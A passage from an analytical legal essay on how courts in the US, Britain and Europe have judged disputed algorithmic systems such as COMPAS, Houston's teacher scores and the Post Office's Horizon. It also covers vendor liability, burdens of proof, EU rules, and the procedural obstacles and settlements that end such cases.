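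Holding both the vendor and the deployer liable is the best approach, provided the vendor answers only for what its own software contributes. Lin's spreadsheet comparison is a sensible way to draw that line. A vendor that merely applies a landlord's rules should not be liable for them, but one that decides how much each fact about a person counts should have to defend those decisions. In the cutoff example, the vendor would have to justify the five-point gap, and the employer would have to justify requiring a score of 75.

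Under Colorado's new act, courts divide fault between developers and deployers, which is fair to the companies but could leave a plaintiff short if one of them cannot pay. If a jury awarded Kopec $100,000 and assigned 60% of the fault to a bankrupt vendor, she would collect only $40,000 under a rule like the one in *Benavides*, where Tesla had to pay only its own share of the compensatory damages. It would be fairer to let her collect the full amount from the hospital, since it chose the vendor.

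## How well have courts judged systems they could not inspect?

Before a court can make a vendor or deployer pay, it has to decide whether the system was at fault, often without seeing how it works. Courts have done this very unevenly. British courts convicted hundreds of people on faulty accounting data, while judges in Texas and the Netherlands ruled against public bodies whose software nobody could check. Four questions help to compare them:

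- Did the court obtain evidence of the system's accuracy?
- Did it understand that evidence?
- Did it put the burden of proof on the side best able to meet it?
- Did the remedy fit the fault?

The Idaho budget case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, does well on all four because the court made the state disclose its formula and later ordered it to fix and test the tool.

### A secret risk score in Wisconsin

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool, which rated Loomis a high risk on all three scales. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge still cited them among his reasons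 for refusing probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years under supervision.

Eric Loomis argued that he could not challenge the risk scores used at his sentencing because the vendor, Northpointe, kept its formula secret. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence without dissent. The court reasoned that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers in the report, such as his 12 past arrests. But accurate answers don't guarantee an accurate score. If the formula gave arrests twice the weight it should have, Loomis could confirm all 12 and still not find the mistake.

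The court had little evidence about the accuracy of COMPAS. Nobody had completed a study of how well it worked in Wisconsin, and the studies from other states conflicted. A 2007 review for California found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending by the state's prisoners, while a 2010 study there gave its general score a value of 0.70, meaning that a randomly chosen person who reoffended would have a higher score than one who did not about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The court said it was "not in a position to evaluate or opine" on the reliability of such research.

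The court didn't understand COMPAS well either. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that "this court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how the tool worked and got few answers. Northpointe offered to file a brief, but the court refused it without giving a reason. The court approved the tool's use of gender even though the two sides disagreed about whether gender counted toward the score or only determined which group an offender was compared with.

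Loomis had to prove that the judge had relied on an improper factor, which was very hard without information that only Northpointe had. The state was in a much better position to test COMPAS. Even without the formula, it could have compared the scores of past offenders in Wisconsin with records of who went on to commit new crimes.

The court required future reports to warn judges that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, that some studies suggest they may rate too many minority offenders as high risk, and that no Wisconsin study exists. Judges must also give independent reasons for the sentence. The warnings give judges reason to doubt the scores but don't indicate how much to adjust them or in which direction, so a judge who sees an 8 out of 10 cannot tell whether to treat it as a 6 or a 9.

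The court's refusal to give Loomis himself a new sentence was more defensible. The sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and Loomis did not argue that his other reasons were too weak to support it.

### Houston's teacher scores

Houston's school district rated teachers with software from SAS, one of the companies that worked on MiDAS. The software, EVAAS, compared the progress of a teacher's students on standardized tests with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error. A teacher whose result was below −2 received the lowest rating. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

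A tiny error could therefore change a teacher's rating. If a teacher's students gained 3 points less than average and the standard error was 1.5, the result was −2.00, just high enough to avoid the lowest rating. A mistake that took another 0.02 points off the students' average gain would lower the result to −2.01 and give the teacher the lowest rating.

Nine teachers and their union sued in 2014. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas let their main due process claim proceed. The district admitted that it did not audit the scores and that teachers could not reproduce them. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them either, despite seeing far more of the code than a teacher could. The district had also told teachers it would not correct individual scores, because it would have to pay to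 rerun the whole analysis and everyone else's scores might change. A teacher would therefore need the data behind every score to be sure her own was right.

Judge Stephen Smith compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over a drug test after the laboratory's urine samples had been destroyed. An appeals court had ruled that the controllers had a right to test the samples themselves. Smith concluded that the teachers needed a similar chance to check their scores. The district objected that this would expose SAS's trade secrets. Smith replied that the proper remedy was to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

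Smith's ruling in the Houston teachers' case handles the burden of proof much better than *Loomis* did. The Wisconsin court was satisfied that Loomis could check the information used to calculate his score, but Smith asked whether anyone could verify the teachers' scores themselves. A deployer that chooses a secret tool should bear the consequences if it can't show that the results are right. The Wisconsin court could answer that COMPAS was only one factor in a sentence. The Houston district said the same about its scores, but Smith found it hard to believe that a hearing officer would ignore the number the district used to identify bad teachers.

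Smith considered only whether the software had calculated the scores correctly. He dismissed a separate claim that the scores did not measure good teaching, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". But a correctly calculated score can still mislead. If 4,000 teachers were all exactly average, about 90 would score below −2 by chance. Education Week (2017) reported that teachers of high-achieving students and of children learning English were at particular risk of low scores.

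The case settled in October 2017, before trial. The district agreed to restrict its use of such scores and to pay $237,000 in legal costs, according to the teachers' union AFT.

### The Post Office convictions

The worst failure involved much simpler software. From 1999 Britain's Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. British courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015, and the Post Office brought most of the prosecutions. The public inquiry reported in 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

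One bug shows how Horizon could create a false debt. In 2015 a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, tried to record a transfer of £8,000 to another branch. The screen froze, she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times. Her accounts were then out by £24,000, although no money was missing.

The courts rarely saw evidence of such bugs. In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra of stealing about £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant. The inquiry heard that a report on a bug affecting about 60 branches had reached the Post Office's lawyers days before her trial, but her defense never received it. The Institute of Advanced Legal Studies' *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020) says judges often refuse to order disclosure when computer evidence is in dispute.

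The burden of proof made this worse. In 2007 the Post Office won a civil case against Lee Castleton, who had no lawyer, over a shortfall of about £26,000. The judge held that Castleton had to prove the branch's accounts wrong because he had signed them, and concluded that Horizon had worked properly. The order to pay the Post Office's legal costs, about £321,000, bankrupted him.

The Post Office argued poorly when it stressed that Horizon handled a huge number of transactions successfully, because courts saw only the branches where something had gone wrong. Suppose 10,000 branches each submit monthly accounts, for a total of 120,000 a year. If a bug creates a false shortfall in one account in 1,000 and theft creates a real one in one in 2,000, there will be 120 false shortfalls and 60 real ones. Two-thirds of the suspects would be innocent, even though 99.9% of the accounts were unaffected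 by the bug.

*Bates v Post Office* finally exposed the errors. Alan Bates and 554 others sued as a group and asked for Fujitsu's Known Error Log, a record of problems and how staff should deal with them. The Post Office first questioned whether the log existed, then disputed its relevance, then said it belonged to Fujitsu. The claimants eventually got it, along with many of Fujitsu's incident reports, and each side's computer expert analyzed them. Former and current Fujitsu staff testified that the company could change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had long denied.

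In December 2019 Judge Peter Fraser found that the original version of Horizon "was not remotely robust" and that its bugs had caused false shortfalls. Unlike most rulings in this field, his contained detailed findings, made after a trial, about how the software had worked.

The remedy took much longer. The Post Office settled the group's claims for £57.75 million just before the ruling, but legal and funding costs left the claimants only about £12 million, or less than £22,000 each. In 2021 the Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions and found that the Post Office's failures to investigate and disclose problems had made the prosecutions an abuse of process. Appeals were so slow that Parliament passed a law in 2024 canceling hundreds of convictions at once.

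Some cases remain unresolved. Lord Beamish, who has campaigned for the subpostmasters, said in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) that the Post Office was opposing the first appeal over Capture, a system some branches used before Horizon. In July, Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reported criticism of slow reviews of about 100 other prosecutions by the government's benefits department.

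### The presumption that computers work correctly

Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to prove that a computer was working properly before they could use its records. Since then, courts have presumed that computers work properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. In *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), the government asked for views on changing this presumption.

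The presumption that computers are reliable is hard to rebut because the organization relying on a system usually holds the evidence against it. But the presumption's role in the Horizon convictions is uncertain. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* notes that, to its author's knowledge, nobody ever quoted the presumption in a subpostmaster's case. Castleton lost partly because he had signed his accounts. Abolishing the presumption might therefore have helped subpostmasters less than an order to disclose the error log.

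In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to a bill on victims and courts that would have removed the legal presumption that computers are reliable. Under her amendment, computer evidence would have been admissible if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. According to Parallel Parliament, she withdrew the amendment after a minister promised to address the problem through the rules of criminal procedure instead.

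The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, approved draft changes on May 1 for ministers to discuss with members of the House of Lords. Its *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026) shows that the changes are meant to promote compliance with existing hearsay laws, a much more modest aim than abolishing the presumption. The committee's next set of amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), mostly took effect on October 5 and did not change the hearsay rules. The presumption apparently still applies, nearly seven years after *Bates*. New criminal rules also would not help someone in Castleton's position, because his was a civil case.

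The committee worried about the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly. The concern is reasonable because almost every prosecution now involves phone messages, emails or digital photographs. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project, suggests distinguishing the direct output of a computer process from a digital recording of something a person did. A shortfall calculated by Horizon would fall into the first group and a text message into the second. Chakrabarti's amendment would also have limited the burden by admitting evidence that nobody disputed.

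### How European courts have handled secrecy

In February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the law behind SyRI, a Dutch system that combined records from many government databases to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The government refused to reveal the risk model, arguing that people could then evade it. It also said the model was simple and did not learn from data. The court replied that it could not check this without seeing the model. It held that the law violated the right to private life because the law offered too little transparency and too few safeguards for such an intrusive system.

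The Dutch court was right to put the burden on the government, but it never found out whether SyRI's warnings were accurate. It might have learned more by letting an independent expert inspect the model in confidence, which would also have addressed the government's worry that disclosure would help fraudsters. Striking down the law was still a fitting remedy, because the fault the court identified was that the legislation itself lacked the necessary safeguards.

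The EU's Court of Justice has since made it harder for scoring companies to avoid such questions. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a bank a poor score for someone who was then refused a loan. EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and the bank made the decision. In December 2023 the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A company in SCHUFA's position therefore cannot avoid the restriction by arguing that its customer made the decision, an argument that succeeded for CoreLogic in Connecticut under a different kind of law.

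*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, concerned how much such a company must explain. A phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check had rated her a poor risk. Information she later got from the credit agency suggested that her credit was good. The court held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how the agency had used her data to reach its result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The agency could instead show how different data would have changed the result. This resembles the testing right that Stewart proposes, except that the agency would choose the tests. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much she can see.

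Spain's Supreme Court went further in September 2025 and ordered the government to release the source code of BOSCO, the software that decides who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Civio, a transparency group, had reported that BOSCO was rejecting people who were entitled to the discount. The government cited intellectual property and security, and two lower courts agreed with it. The Supreme Court held that the public's interest in checking how the state applies the law outweighed these concerns. Source code is especially useful here because the eligibility rules are public, so a programmer can check the code against them line by line.

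The courts did not measure a system's error rate in any of these four cases, but their rulings give people a better chance of measuring it themselves. The two Court of Justice rulings let people ask for an explanation without suing first. An American plaintiff usually has to survive a motion to dismiss before getting anything similar.

### New EU rules on defective products

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software and other products placed on the market from December 9, 2026, an injured person must still prove a defect, harm and a causal link between them. But once they present enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence and, if necessary, to present it in a form that is easy to understand. The court must protect trade secrets and limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate.

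The directive also lets people rely on presumptions, which the company can rebut.

| What has happened or what the injured person shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence | A defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm | A defect |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in normal use | A defect |
| The product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect | Causation |
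| Proof is excessively difficult, for instance because the product is so complex, but a defect or causation is likely | A defect, causation or both |

The first presumption gives companies a strong reason to look for their records. The judge in *Benavides* declined to treat the defect as proved even though Tesla's crash data was missing. Under the directive, a company that failed to produce such data would have to prove that its product was not defective.

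The last row will probably cause the most argument, because judges will have to decide when proof is "excessively" difficult and what makes a defect likely. An injured person can't rely on a product's complexity alone and must also show that a defect or a causal link is likely. That requirement addresses companies' fair objection that complex products are not necessarily bad ones.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, property damage and loss of personal data files. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial losses, so it would rarely help someone refused a job, a loan or a benefit. The European Commission proposed separate rules to make fault easier to prove in other claims over AI, but withdrew them in 2025.

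### Do judges need technical expertise?

*Loomis* is good evidence that courts need outside help to judge such systems. The justices could not weigh the conflicting studies of COMPAS or establish how it used gender. Justice Abrahamson quoted Judge Richard Posner's remark that most judges are generalists who increasingly face complexities they struggle to understand, and she recommended accepting more briefs from outsiders. Courts can also appoint a neutral expert, which would have been better than relying on Northpointe, whose business depended on COMPAS.

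By contrast, the Horizon cases suggest that expertise is of little use to a judge who lacks the evidence, although this is only one comparison. The judge who ruled against Castleton in 2007 and Fraser, the judge who exposed Horizon's errors in 2019, had both sat in England's specialist court for technology and construction disputes. They reached opposite conclusions about the same system largely because Fraser had the error log, thousands of other internal records, two experts and well-funded lawyers on both sides.

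Courts can instead test a system's results and require whoever relies on it to prove that it works. A judge doesn't need to understand a formula to learn that 40% of the people it rated high-risk never reoffended. Houston's school district could not show that its scores were right, and Judge Smith could recognize that problem without knowing statistics.

American rule-makers face the same choice. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) has drafted a federal rule for AI output presented at trial without an expert witness, such as a face match reported by someone who merely "pressed the button". The side offering the output would have to show that the method is reliable, as it would for an expert's opinion. Some commenters wanted to require an expert every time, while others thought unbiased validation tests could be enough. The current draft ordinarily requires an expert but allows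 other proof in exceptional circumstances. In May 2026 the committee decided to study the draft further.

Such a rule would not have helped Loomis, because rules of evidence generally don't apply at sentencing. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin therefore never considered whether COMPAS met the standard for expert testimony.

Good test results would often be more useful than an expert, because even the developers of a trained model may be unable to explain a particular output. But someone still has to judge whether the test conditions resemble those of the case, and tests of face recognition on mug shots often don't. Testing outcomes also requires a right answer to compare them with, and for systems that rate teachers, there is no agreed measure of a good teacher.

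The burden of proof should therefore fall by default on whoever relies on the system, at least when its output is disputed and important to the case. This would have prevented more of the harm in these cases than technical training for judges. Courts would then need experts mainly to check the tests that companies and agencies offer, which more often requires a good grasp of statistics than an ability to read code.

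## Why do so many cases end without a ruling on the system?

Rules about who must prove that software works matter only if a court reaches that question. Many lawsuits end earlier because of a contract the plaintiff accepted, the kind of injury, who the defendant is or the difficulty of deciding thousands of claims together, and most of the others settle.

### Arbitration, standing, immunity and preemption

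The first obstacle is often an arbitration clause, in which a worker or customer agrees to take disputes to a private arbitrator. A 1925 federal law makes courts enforce most of these clauses, to give people a cheaper and faster alternative to trial. Since 2011 the Supreme Court has let companies use them to block class actions. An arbitrator can examine software closely, but the hearing is private and the decision sets no precedent.

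Stewart lists a 2021 case in which drivers challenged their removal from Uber's app and lost because the court enforced an arbitration clause. The labor scholar Alexander Colvin estimated in 2018 that mandatory arbitration covered 56% of nonunion private-sector workers in the United States. These clauses do not stop the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission from suing, because the commission never signed the contract.

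The standing requirement limits courts to real disputes and leaves general complaints about policy to elected officials. In the TransUnion case, it left 6,332 people without damages, although the same crude name check had flagged them. It can also end a whole lawsuit. Neuhtah Opiotennione sued apartment managers who, as Yu and Hutson describe the claim, had used Facebook's targeting to show housing ads only to people aged 50 and under. In 2025 a federal appeals court agreed that she lacked standing because she had not shown that the practice had harmed her personally, which is hard to do when the ad never appeared.

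Two kinds of immunity protect governments and their officials. States are generally immune from damages claims in federal court, so people who wrongly lost Medicaid in Tennessee could win a full trial without getting compensation. Individual officials have qualified immunity, which spares them from paying damages unless the law had already clearly prohibited what they did. In *Cahoo v. SAS*, an appeals court relied on qualified immunity in 2019 to end the equal protection claims against Michigan's unemployment officials, though the due process claim continued.

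Qualified immunity lets officials make difficult decisions without risking their savings. But officials who adopt new technology get extra protection, because courts have seldom ruled on its use. A judge may also grant immunity without deciding whether the conduct was unlawful, and the next official can then argue that the law is still unclear.

Under preemption, federal law overrides state law, which serves Congress's wish for one national set of rules. Preemption ended five of the seven claims against UnitedHealth before any court had examined nH Predict's estimates.

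### Section 230 and *Force v. Facebook*

Section 230, passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Congress wanted websites to be able to host and moderate millions of posts without being liable for each one.

In *Force v. Facebook, Inc* (2019), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, American victims of Hamas attacks in Israel and their relatives alleged that Facebook had helped Hamas by recommending the group's content to people likely to be interested. The opinion describes algorithms that used people's past behavior to predict which posts would engage them, and others that suggested new friends, partly based on shared membership in Facebook groups.

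In *Force v. Facebook, Inc.*, the court upheld the dismissal by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that publishers have always decided what to show and to whom, and that using an algorithm to do so made no difference. Chief Judge Robert Katzmann (2019) disagreed. He imagined an acquaintance who reads everything a writer has published, then calls to recommend another author the writer should meet. Katzmann argued that the acquaintance is acting as a matchmaker and delivering his own message, which is different from publishing the other author's work.

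The court in *Force v. Facebook* never evaluated whether the algorithm had caused any harm, as Yu and Hutson point out. Stewart counts *Force* as a case with full access to the system, even though it ended before discovery. In May 2020, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to SCOTUSblog's *Force v. Facebook Inc*.

The main argument for the immunity is that it protects speech. EFF (2019), a digital rights group, told the court that without the immunity, platforms would be less willing to host what people write. A company that risks a lawsuit over every recommendation may well remove lawful posts about terrorism along with unlawful ones. Goldman, in *Second Circuit Issues Powerful Section 230 Win to Facebook*, thought the ruling should end lawsuits that accuse social media companies of materially supporting terrorists.

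Other judges have since moved toward Katzmann's view. In 2024 the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about what to display as the platform's own expression. Later that year, a federal appeals court reasoned in *Anderson v. TikTok* that TikTok's recommendations were therefore its own speech, which Section 230 doesn't cover. Some appeals judges in California took a similar position in April 2026, according to AEI's *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230*. SIIA and CCIA (2026), two technology industry groups, argue that recommending content is a traditional editorial job whether a person or an algorithm does it. Meta's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, filed in August 2026, asks the Supreme Court to decide how far the immunity goes.

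The outcome matters less for the other systems in these lawsuits. A tenant score or a hiring rating is the company's own output, so the company would struggle to argue that someone else provided it.

### The Wells Fargo class ruling

A class judgment binds everyone in the class, so it is fair only if their claims share something important. Plaintiffs must identify at least one question whose answer would settle a central issue in every member's claim.

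Black and Latino applicants for Wells Fargo mortgages tried to sue the bank as a class after Bloomberg reported on its approval rates. Wells Fargo had approved 47% of Black homeowners' refinancing applications in 2020, compared with 71% for other lenders combined, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Wells Fargo Mortgage Discrimination Litigation*. The applicants alleged that the bank's underwriting software resulted in "digital redlining" and expected a class of at least 119,100 people.

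The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Class Certification* (2025) explains how the bank handled an application:

1. A program called CORE collected the application data and guided staff through the process.
2. A scorecard turned credit bureau data into a score. It used no AI, and its logic fitted on two or three sheets of paper.
3. Another program, the Risk Engine, assigned the applicant to a credit risk class. The part that did this contained 14,000 rules.
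4. A human underwriter saw the results and decided whether to approve the loan.

The plaintiffs' expert found that white applicants had higher approval rates even after she accounted for the main underwriting factors. The bank's expert largely accepted that result but said someone would have to read at least a sample of the rejected applicants' files to tell why they had been rejected.

Judge James Donato refused to certify any class in August 2025. The plaintiffs had shown a gap but had no evidence connecting it to the software. He wrote that a trial could not produce a common answer to the question "why was I denied" without some "glue" holding the decisions together.

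Suppose a bank approves 70% of white applicants and 60% of equally creditworthy Black applicants. One biased rule in the bank's software might lower every Black applicant's chance of approval by ten percentage points. Or the software might be fair, while ten of the bank's 50 underwriters approve only 20% of Black applicants and the other 40 approve 70%. If each underwriter handles the same number of Black applicants, the overall rate is still 60%. Comparing approval rates gives the same result in both cases, but all the Black applicants have the same complaint only in the first.

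The plaintiffs had a possible way to tell these apart. They said the bank itself had found three potential proxies for race in its scorecard: serious negative marks, the average age of a person's credit accounts and recent credit inquiries. An expert could have removed these factors, recalculated the scores and counted how many people moved to a better risk class. The plaintiffs would also have had to show that underwriters followed the risk classes.

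Donato's demand for evidence of a shared cause was reasonable after more than two years of discovery. But whether the scorecard caused the gap is arguably a common question, because if it did not, the claim about the scorecard would fail for everyone at once. The ruling also makes it harder for applicants to challenge a complicated system as a group, even when the same rules apply to all of them.

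Another appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, was more receptive to a claim about a single algorithm. In February 2026 it revived part of a proposed class action against Navy Federal Credit Union, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fourth Circuit revives class action challenging Navy Federal’s mortgage lending practices* (2026). The plaintiffs alleged that one underwriting algorithm had applied to all applicants, and that was enough for the court to let them pursue a class seeking a change in the lender's practices. The court rejected a class for damages because the applicants had sought different loans in different states and had different losses. Unlike Donato, who had the evidence, the court was judging only the complaint.

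A class is easier to certify when the software made the same identifiable mistake for every member. In *Order re Motion for Class Certification* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California partly certified a class of Wells Fargo borrowers. The bank's software had overstated lawyers' fees, so the bank wrongly refused some borrowers easier loan terms.

Donato's order left the eight named plaintiffs to try their claims individually, and the case was still listed as ongoing in July 2026. The bank's shareholders sued separately over its hiring and lending and won a settlement that includes a $100 million mortgage assistance fund, according to Bloomberg Government's *Wells Fargo’s $110 Million Discrimination Settlement is Approved* (2026). The fund is for low- and moderate-income borrowers, who may never have applied to Wells Fargo.

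### How often each exit decides a case

Yu and Hutson found that arbitration, standing and Section 230 often ended cases before a court considered the harm, but they did not count how often. In their data, Section 230 could have ended at most 27 cases, the number in which platforms were sued over recommendation, ranking and moderation systems. That is about 8% of the 342 opinions that remain after removing those about AI in the court process.

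Plaintiffs lost 18 of the cases in Stewart's collection. Six of those were against online platforms, and at least three ended because of arbitration clauses, so half of the losses are not evidence of whether the software worked. The collection is too small and selective to give a reliable rate for all lawsuits.

Qualified immunity may decide fewer cases than many people think. In a 2017 study of 1,183 civil rights lawsuits against police, the legal scholar Joanna Schwartz found that it was the reason for dismissal in 3.9% of the cases where defendants could have raised it. That figure leaves out people turned away by lawyers who expected an immunity defense.

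The most common reason is that the two sides settle. They can usually end a case whenever they agree, which saves money and gives the plaintiff a guaranteed result. A judge must approve a class settlement as fair but doesn't have to decide what happened. The iTutorGroup case ended in a settlement.

### What people received, and how long it took

The table covers seven cases with reasonably clear dates. Relief here means the first settlement that paid people substantial compensation or, if there was none, the final order or settlement on how the system could be used.

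| System | First use to relief | Money per affected person | What happened to the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon, Britain | 20 years (1999–2019) | Less than £22,000 after costs | Kept, in later versions |
| Rite Aid face recognition | 11 years (2012–2023) | None | Stopped in 2020, then banned for five years |
| MiDAS, Michigan | 9 years (2013–2022) | Unclear, as the $20 million class was smaller than the group accused | Fully automated fraud decisions stopped in 2015 |
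| Detroit police face searches | At least 7 years (2017–2024) | $300,000 for Robert Williams | Kept, with new limits |
| Robodebt, Australia | 6 years (2015–2021) | Up to about A$1,360 on average from both settlements, besides refunds | Withdrawn in 2019 |
| Idaho's 2011 budget formula | 5 years (2011–2016) | No damages, but services restored during the case | Kept, with an order to fix and test it |
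| iTutorGroup hiring software | 3 years (2020–2023) | Less than $1,825 | US hiring had already stopped |

The median delay is seven years, but these are well-known cases, so the figure may not be typical. Some people got help sooner. A 2017 settlement in a separate federal case required Michigan to review its fraud accusations, and in November 2019 Australia's government conceded in court that one woman's Robodebt was unlawful. Later compensation schemes paid many subpostmasters far more than the Horizon settlement did.

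In four of the seven cases, the disputed practice had stopped before the plaintiffs got the relief listed in the table. The settlements in these cases mainly addressed past harm, so they are weak evidence that settlements force companies and agencies to fix their software.

Payments also depend on whether people sue individually or as a group. Williams received compensation for his own arrest, and anyone else whom Detroit's police wrongly arrested would have to sue separately. Mass settlements divide a fixed sum among many people whose losses vary.

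### Did anyone check compliance?

The Meta housing case had the best oversight, because an outside reviewer had numerical targets to check. Detroit audits its own past cases, although a court can enforce the city's new rules. SafeRent needs outside experts only if it wants to score voucher holders again. Rite Aid closed and iTutorGroup had stopped hiring in the United States, so there was little left to check at either company.

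Judges sometimes have little power to insist on supervising a settlement. Orrick InfoBytes (2026) reports on a Texas case over predatory land sales, which did not involve an algorithm. Federal and state authorities had asked the court to oversee their settlement, but when the judge questioned its terms, the parties withdrew that request and ended the case by agreement. The judge criticized the settlement but dismissed the case.

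A promise to test software is much stronger if an outsider receives the results and can go back to court. Otherwise the people affected may have to discover the same fault again and bring a new lawsuit.

### Are these limits worth their cost?

Defendants need some protection from weak claims. Discovery can cost a company millions of dollars even if its software is sound, and the threat of a huge class verdict can push it to settle. Limits on class actions also protect people with strong claims, who could otherwise lose in a badly argued group case. Both sides value finality, since a plaintiff who needs money may prefer a modest payment now to a possible victory in ten years.

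Individual lawsuits are not a realistic substitute for a class action. If each of the 119,100 people in the proposed Wells Fargo class had a two-day trial, one judge sitting 250 days a year would need about 950 years to hear them all. Almost none of these people will sue on their own, because an expert study of the bank's software could easily cost more than one applicant would recover.

Ending cases early is also a poor way to screen out bad claims about software. An arbitration clause protects a company whether its system is accurate or faulty. The Navy Federal applicants lost their damages class before discovery, but Donato ruled on the Wells Fargo class after the parties had exchanged evidence, so the public learned that the bank's expert largely accepted the racial gap. A fairer compromise would be to keep the limits on damages but let regulators examine the system whenever a private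 case ends without a ruling on it.

### Settlements and public inquiries

Robodebt allows an unusually direct comparison between settlements and inquiries, because the same scheme led to a settlement, a royal commission and then a second settlement. The 2021 settlement paid compensation but left hidden much of what officials had known. After the royal commission published the documents, the second settlement offered up to about four times as much as the first.

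Settlements are better than inquiries at setting out detailed remedies. Detroit's agreement specifies what evidence police need before a photo lineup, whereas an inquiry can only recommend such a rule. But the parties to a settlement choose what to disclose, and the defendant usually wants to disclose as little as possible.

Inquiries have weaknesses too. A government has to order them, often into its predecessor's mistakes, and they may take years. They also rarely examine ordinary private vendors. For smaller questions, a regulator can do something similar much more cheaply. The US health department's inspector general, for example, reviewed a sample of Medicare Advantage denials without waiting for a patient to sue.
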